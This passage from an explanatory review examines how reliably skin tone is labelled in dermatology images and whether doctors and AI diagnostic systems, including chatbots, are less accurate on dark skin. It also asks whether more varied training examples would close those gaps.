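STAR-ED could in principle count pictures by disease, because the document service it relies on can also extract captions. But each disease would have few pictures, so errors would matter even more. If a book had ten pictures of psoriasis, all on light skin, a program with a false-alarm rate of 10% would label at least one of them dark about 65% of the time, assuming independent errors. The publisher could easily conclude that the book already covered psoriasis on dark skin. For a single disease, looking at the pictures would be quicker and safer.

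### Where light ends and dark begins

The textbook and orthopaedic counts depend on where the labeller divides Fitzpatrick type IV from type V. Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, asked three people to rate photographs of 90 hospital patients' foreheads and cheeks. Each rater was consistent when rating the same pictures again. All three put the patients in nearly the same order from light to dark, but they agreed much less on the Fitzpatrick type. Kappa, here with partial credit for near misses, was 0.63 for one pair of raters but only 0.29 for another.

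This result casts some doubt on STAR-ED's figures, because two people can agree perfectly on which patients are darker and still report different shares of dark skin if they set the cutoff at different points on the scale.

The raters also favoured the middle of the scale. They tended to give lighter ratings to patients who had described themselves as dark, and darker ratings to those who had described themselves as light. If the people who labelled the textbooks did the same, they may have labelled some dark skin as type IV and so undercounted dark skin. The patients had no mirror when they rated themselves, though, so the patients' own errors may explain some of the difference.

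Using only two groups helps because a picture still counts as light if a labeller confuses type II with type III. Tadesse and colleagues also note that trained non-experts can perform about as well as experts. But mistakes around type IV still matter, and that type is particularly hard to identify. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) had online volunteers label magnified pictures of skin lesions. The volunteers chose the same type as the patient's dermatologist for 79.6% of type VI pictures but only 36.1% of type IV ones.

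The Monk scale, an alternative to Fitzpatrick, did not improve agreement among raters in the study by Cu and colleagues. Kappa ranged from 0.30 to 0.64, almost the same as for Fitzpatrick. Its ten tones also give people more ways to disagree. In the face collection that Matias and colleagues built, annotators chose the same Monk tone 38.8% of the time, though they were within one tone of each other 88% of the time.

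The Monk scale seems to match measured colour somewhat better than the Fitzpatrick scale. Weir and colleagues, who include two of the STAR-ED authors, compared both scales with readings from a colour meter, a device that measures skin under its own light. They recruited 64 patients across all six Fitzpatrick types and had meter readings for 47. Monk scored 2.70 and Fitzpatrick 10.59 on an index of how tightly each category grouped similar colours, where lower is better. A second index showed only weak grouping for both. The comparison is a little unfair to STAR-ED, because the dermatologists in Weir's study assigned Fitzpatrick types by asking about sunburn and tanning, while STAR-ED's labellers judged colour by eye.

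Judging skin tone by eye has its own biases. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) compared ratings from large groups of volunteers with readings from a calibrated colour meter. Volunteers rating photographs of faces seemed to allow somewhat for differences between cameras, but race and other factors also influenced their ratings. Many textbook pictures are close-ups that show no face, which may reduce this bias.

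A colour meter avoids most of these biases, but it has to touch the patient's skin. Calculating the colour from a picture gives different results. Weir and colleagues computed the individual typology angle from magnified skin images and compared it with meter readings from the same patches of skin. Agreement ranged from 0.00 to 0.19, where 1 is perfect, even though the researchers had calibrated the cameras. Textbook photographs come from many cameras and clinics, usually with no record of the lighting.

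## Do doctors and AI systems do worse on dark skin because they saw too few examples?

A shortage of dark skin in textbooks matters most if it makes diagnosis less accurate. That involves two claims. The first is that doctors and AI systems diagnose disease less accurately on dark skin, and the second is that this is partly because they have seen too few pictures of it. STAR-ED tested neither claim and says only that the shortage could contribute to missed diagnoses. Other researchers have tested the first claim and mostly confirmed it. The second is much harder to test, especially in doctors.

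### How much worse doctors do

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested doctors from 39 countries in an online experiment, reported in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. Matthew Groh had also led the team that assembled Fitzpatrick17k, and Daneshjou was a co-author here. The researchers chose 364 photographs of 46 diseases, with roughly equal numbers for each Fitzpatrick type, and divided light skin from dark at the same point as STAR-ED. The doctors got no patient history and could name up to three diseases for each photograph. The main results use the first ten answers from each of 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care physicians.

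| | Dermatologists | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease among the three named | 38% | 19% |
| Shortfall on dark skin | 3 points (not significant) | 4 points |
| Right disease named first | 27% | 14% |
| Shortfall on dark skin | 5 points | 3 points |

The scores are low because even specialists find it hard to diagnose from a photograph alone. A shortfall of a few points is therefore large relative to the scores. For first choices, it equals about a fifth of each group's average accuracy.

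The accuracy gap between light and dark skin also varied widely by disease. Dermatologists' first choices were 18 to 20 percentage points less accurate on dark skin for atopic dermatitis (a common form of eczema), Lyme disease and pityriasis rosea (a common rash). For cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can look like a rash, they were 10 points less accurate. Dermatologists were also less likely to recommend a biopsy for this cancer when the skin was dark, and more likely to recommend one for atopic dermatitis and pityriasis rosea, which are not life-threatening. In a clinic, those choices could delay treatment for the cancer and lead to unnecessary biopsies for other patients.

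A smaller study, *Evaluation of dermatologic diagnostic ability on skin of colour* (Greene, Ghalambor and colleagues, 2024), found no statistically significant overall gap. In it, 91 medical students in Arizona took a multiple-choice quiz on 15 conditions. The half who saw the conditions on white skin scored 61.7%, and the half who saw them on skin of colour scored 66.2%.

Although the sample was small, the published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 points worse on skin of colour to 10.5 points better, which excludes a four-point shortfall like the one among Groh's doctors. The choice of pictures is a more likely explanation for the result than the small sample. Each quiz had only one picture per condition, so a few easy pictures could hide a gap or create one. Groh's experiment used many more pictures, though it too compared photographs of different patients.

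The Arizona students did better on white skin for psoriasis, chickenpox and melanoma, and better on skin of colour for neurofibroma (a benign nerve tumour) and tinea versicolor (a fungal infection that changes the skin's pigment). Greene and colleagues note that other studies have found a similar pattern, with students recognising red conditions more easily on white skin and pigment changes more easily on skin of colour. Part of the gap may therefore come from how visible a disease is on each skin tone, regardless of how many examples a student has seen.

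### Would more examples help doctors?

Groh and colleagues found some evidence that experience matters. Primary care physicians who said most or all of their patients were white were seven percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light. For dermatologists, the mix of patients made no significant difference. The primary care result is only a correlation, and doctors with mostly white patients may also differ in where they trained and what they were taught.

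In a British study, *Does clinical exposure to different skin tones during training improve diagnostic ability?*, Shammoon, Coulson and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect and did not find it. They quizzed 411 final-year medical students and doctors who had qualified abroad. The 22 questions covered 11 conditions, each shown once on white skin and once on skin of colour, with a short description of the case. On average, participants scored about four percentage points lower on skin of colour, much the same gap as in Groh's experiment.

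The 224 participants who had mostly seen non-white patients did worse on skin of colour by an average of 0.46 questions out of 11, compared with 0.40 for those who had mostly seen white patients. The difference between the two groups was far from significant. If seeing more patients with dark skin closes this gap, it should have been smaller in the first group.

This is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the claim. "Non-white" is a poor measure of dark skin, and only 41 of the 224 had mostly seen Black patients. That group also included more qualified doctors than the other, which was nearly all students. The margin of error is wide enough that seeing mostly non-white patients could have halved the gap without the study detecting it.

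Shammoon and colleagues conclude that medical schools need more varied teaching pictures because seeing patients is not enough. They may be right, since a textbook picture comes with the correct diagnosis, whereas a student in a clinic may never learn what a rash was. But the researchers did not record which pictures the participants had studied, so their results cannot show that better textbooks would help where seeing patients did not.

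Teaching experiments test this more directly. *Testing undergraduate medical students' ability to correctly identify skin conditions* (Abeck, Heinen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 142 students at the University of Hamburg who were tested before and after a compulsory 90-minute seminar, half of it on skin-type diversity. The students had to recognise eight conditions on Fitzpatrick skin types IV to VI, choosing from six answers for each. Their average score rose from 54.8% to 92.5%, even though the second test used new photographs.

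The improvement is impressive, but the students took the second test at the end of the same session, on the eight conditions they had just studied. The study had no control group because the seminar was compulsory and all students had to receive the same content. The test also included no pictures of light skin, so it could not measure a gap between skin tones or show that the seminar had closed one. On the first test, students scored lowest on melasma (brown patches, usually on the face) and keloids (overgrown scars), both more common in people with darker skin. They may not have known these diseases well on any skin tone.

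*Training Medical Students/Medical Practitioners to Diagnose Dermatologic Conditions in Skin of Color* (Lee, Thandi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight teaching studies with 667 participants. All eight reported some improvement, but only three used objective tests of knowledge. The others relied on measures such as students' confidence, which is a poor substitute for such tests. In Hamburg, students' ratings of their own ability were almost unrelated to their scores.

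The most useful study in the review is of a two-week course by Hardin and colleagues, because it tested students on both light and dark skin. The course first trained students to recognise diseases by overall appearance, without explicit rules, and their performance on skin of colour got worse. Hardin's team then added workshops and patient cards for specific skin tones. The overall gap between light and dark skin disappeared, though a gap remained for melanoma. Teaching can probably close much of the gap, but students may need explanation as well as pictures.

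Better pictures would also not fix other causes of late diagnosis. Shammoon and colleagues mention unequal access to care and lower trust in health services. Melanoma is less common in people with darker skin, but doctors often find it at a later stage. Abeck and colleagues attribute the later diagnosis partly to acral lentiginous melanoma, a type that grows on the palms, soles or nails. Sunlight does not cause it, so doctors who focus on sun-exposed skin can miss it. A textbook could help by telling doctors to check patients' feet, but that is a different lesson from how a disease looks on dark skin.

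### Retraining a model

Researchers can retrain an AI system on different images and test it again. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) did this with the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford clinics. Biopsies had established whether each lesion was cancerous. The team compared Fitzpatrick skin types I–II with types V–VI, matching the two groups as far as possible by diagnosis, age, sex and date.

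They tested three algorithms that had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.94 on their developers' own test pictures. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Algorithm | Types I–II | Types V–VI | Types I–II, retrained | Types V–VI, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

DeepDerm did no better than guessing on dark skin. ModelDerm caught 41% of the cancers on the lightest skin and 12% on the darkest. The team then retrained DeepDerm and HAM 10000 on 60% of the DDI pictures and tested them on pictures held back from training, repeating this with 20 random splits. Retraining closed the gap for both. The team could not retrain ModelDerm because they could use it only through a website. They also tried three training methods meant to make DeepDerm's performance more equal across skin tones without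 new pictures, but these did not reduce the gap.

This is much stronger evidence than any of the studies of doctors, but 32 of the 48 cancers on dark skin were uncommon types, compared with 7 of the 49 on the lightest skin. When Daneshjou and colleagues removed uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's gap between light and dark skin disappeared, while the other two algorithms still did worse on dark skin. Retraining could therefore have helped partly by giving the algorithms examples of uncommon cancers. To isolate the effect of skin tone, researchers could retrain one copy of an algorithm on images of light skin only and another on images of both light and dark skin, with the same diseases in both sets.

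Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, argue that unfamiliar diseases are a bigger problem than skin tone. They trained a model on pictures of skin tumours, then tested how well its features could sort other pictures into categories. Its balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across categories) was 0.62 on familiar tumours and 0.21 on a collection of mostly other conditions. In a separate test of four models on DDI, the gap between skin-tone groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.18, and the group with the worst results varied by model. The tumour model did worst on the lightest skin.

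That comparison is rough because the DDI test had two categories and the disease test had seven, so the sizes of the gaps are not directly comparable. Each skin-tone group also had only 55 to 77 test pictures, too few to show reliably which group did worst. But *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) also found that an AI model's errors were related to the type of disease and not to patients' demographics.

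Training on equal numbers of pictures may not be enough to make AI equally accurate on lighter and darker skin. Aggarwal (2021), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, trained separate models on equal numbers of pictures of each. The model for lighter skin identified melanoma with 60% accuracy and the one for darker skin with 53%, according to a review by Dowie (2025), *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*. With only 150 pictures in each set, the difference could be chance. Or lesions may be harder to pick out on darker skin because they contrast less with it, in which case a model would need more pictures of darker skin to do equally well.

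### Newer models

Recent tests still tend to find that AI systems are less accurate on dark skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a December 2025 analysis of 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher on Fitzpatrick types I–III than on IV–VI. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (Nijjer, Bui and colleagues, 2025) reported that SkinGPT-4, a chatbot for skin disease, was about ten points less accurate on the darkest skin than on the lightest, although the paper's fairness figures are hard to reconcile with each other.

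General-purpose chatbots matter more because so many people ask them about their health. Dowie describes a 2025 test of ChatGPT-4o that found a large gap for melanoma. *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the DDI photographs in February and March 2026. It gave three points if the correct diagnosis came first, two if second and one if third. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) used a different collection and found no significant gap.

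| Model | Test | Lightest skin | Darkest skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | Accuracy for melanoma | 71% | 42% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | Average points out of 3, cancers in DDI | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average points out of 3, cancers in DDI | 2.10 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | Accuracy from three suggested diagnoses, magnified images | 66% | 70% |

Gemini's gap is large, but Bhagwat's team used the same 48 cancers on dark skin as Daneshjou's, which include an excess of rare types. The team did not measure how much of the gap those types explain. On benign lesions, ChatGPT 5.2 scored slightly higher on the darkest skin than on the lightest, though the difference was not significant. Telling the chatbots the patient's skin type did not significantly improve their accuracy.

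Frederickson and colleagues' result is only partly reassuring. They used equal numbers of lesions from five skin-tone groups, but the collection had only six pictures of the darkest skin, so they merged these with the next group. GPT-5.2 was also right only 56% of the time when asked whether a magnified lesion was malignant. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model had little room to do worse on dark skin.

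### One shortage, two kinds of student

Doctors and AI systems can both see too few examples of dark skin because they sometimes learn from the same pictures. Fitzpatrick17k, a collection used to train many models, draws its images from two online atlases that show mostly light skin. Researchers still use it. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) describes a model built to work equally well on all skin types, and reports a score of 41.4% on Fitzpatrick17k for the skin-type group where the model did worst.

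Better teaching atlases would not fix every model, because some are trained on images from other sources, which can lack dark skin. HAM 10000 was trained on a collection of magnified images of lesions, and DeepDerm on a mixture of hospital collections, research archives and pictures from the web.

Doctors can also pass on their mistakes when they label training pictures. Three dermatologists judged the DDI photographs by eye, and among the common diseases they caught 93% of cancers on the lightest skin but only 62% on the darkest. They were less ready to call any lesion on dark skin malignant, so they also raised fewer false alarms there. A model trained on such labels could also become less likely to classify lesions on dark skin as malignant. The 62% figure is based on just 16 cancers, so the true rate could be quite different.

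AI advice can also influence doctors' diagnoses. In Groh's experiment, doctors made a diagnosis, then saw an AI system's suggestion and decided whether to use it. The basic system was right 47% of the time and did about equally well on all skin types. For some doctors, the researchers secretly corrected most of its mistakes, raising its accuracy to 84%. The advice improved the accuracy of both dermatologists and primary care physicians by more than 33%, but it widened the primary care physicians' accuracy gap between light and dark skin. The system's similar accuracy across skin types didn't make the doctors equally accurate, perhaps because they still had to judge when to trust it.

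The evidence that more varied examples improve diagnosis is better for AI than for doctors, because Daneshjou and colleagues could change the training pictures of an algorithm with a known gap and measure the gap again. Dermatologists can't repeat medical school with different pictures, but researchers could randomly assign students to different sets of teaching pictures and test them on light and dark skin months later. Lee and colleagues call for randomised trials at several medical schools that check how long the learning lasts and whether patients benefit. None of the eight studies they reviewed measured patient outcomes.
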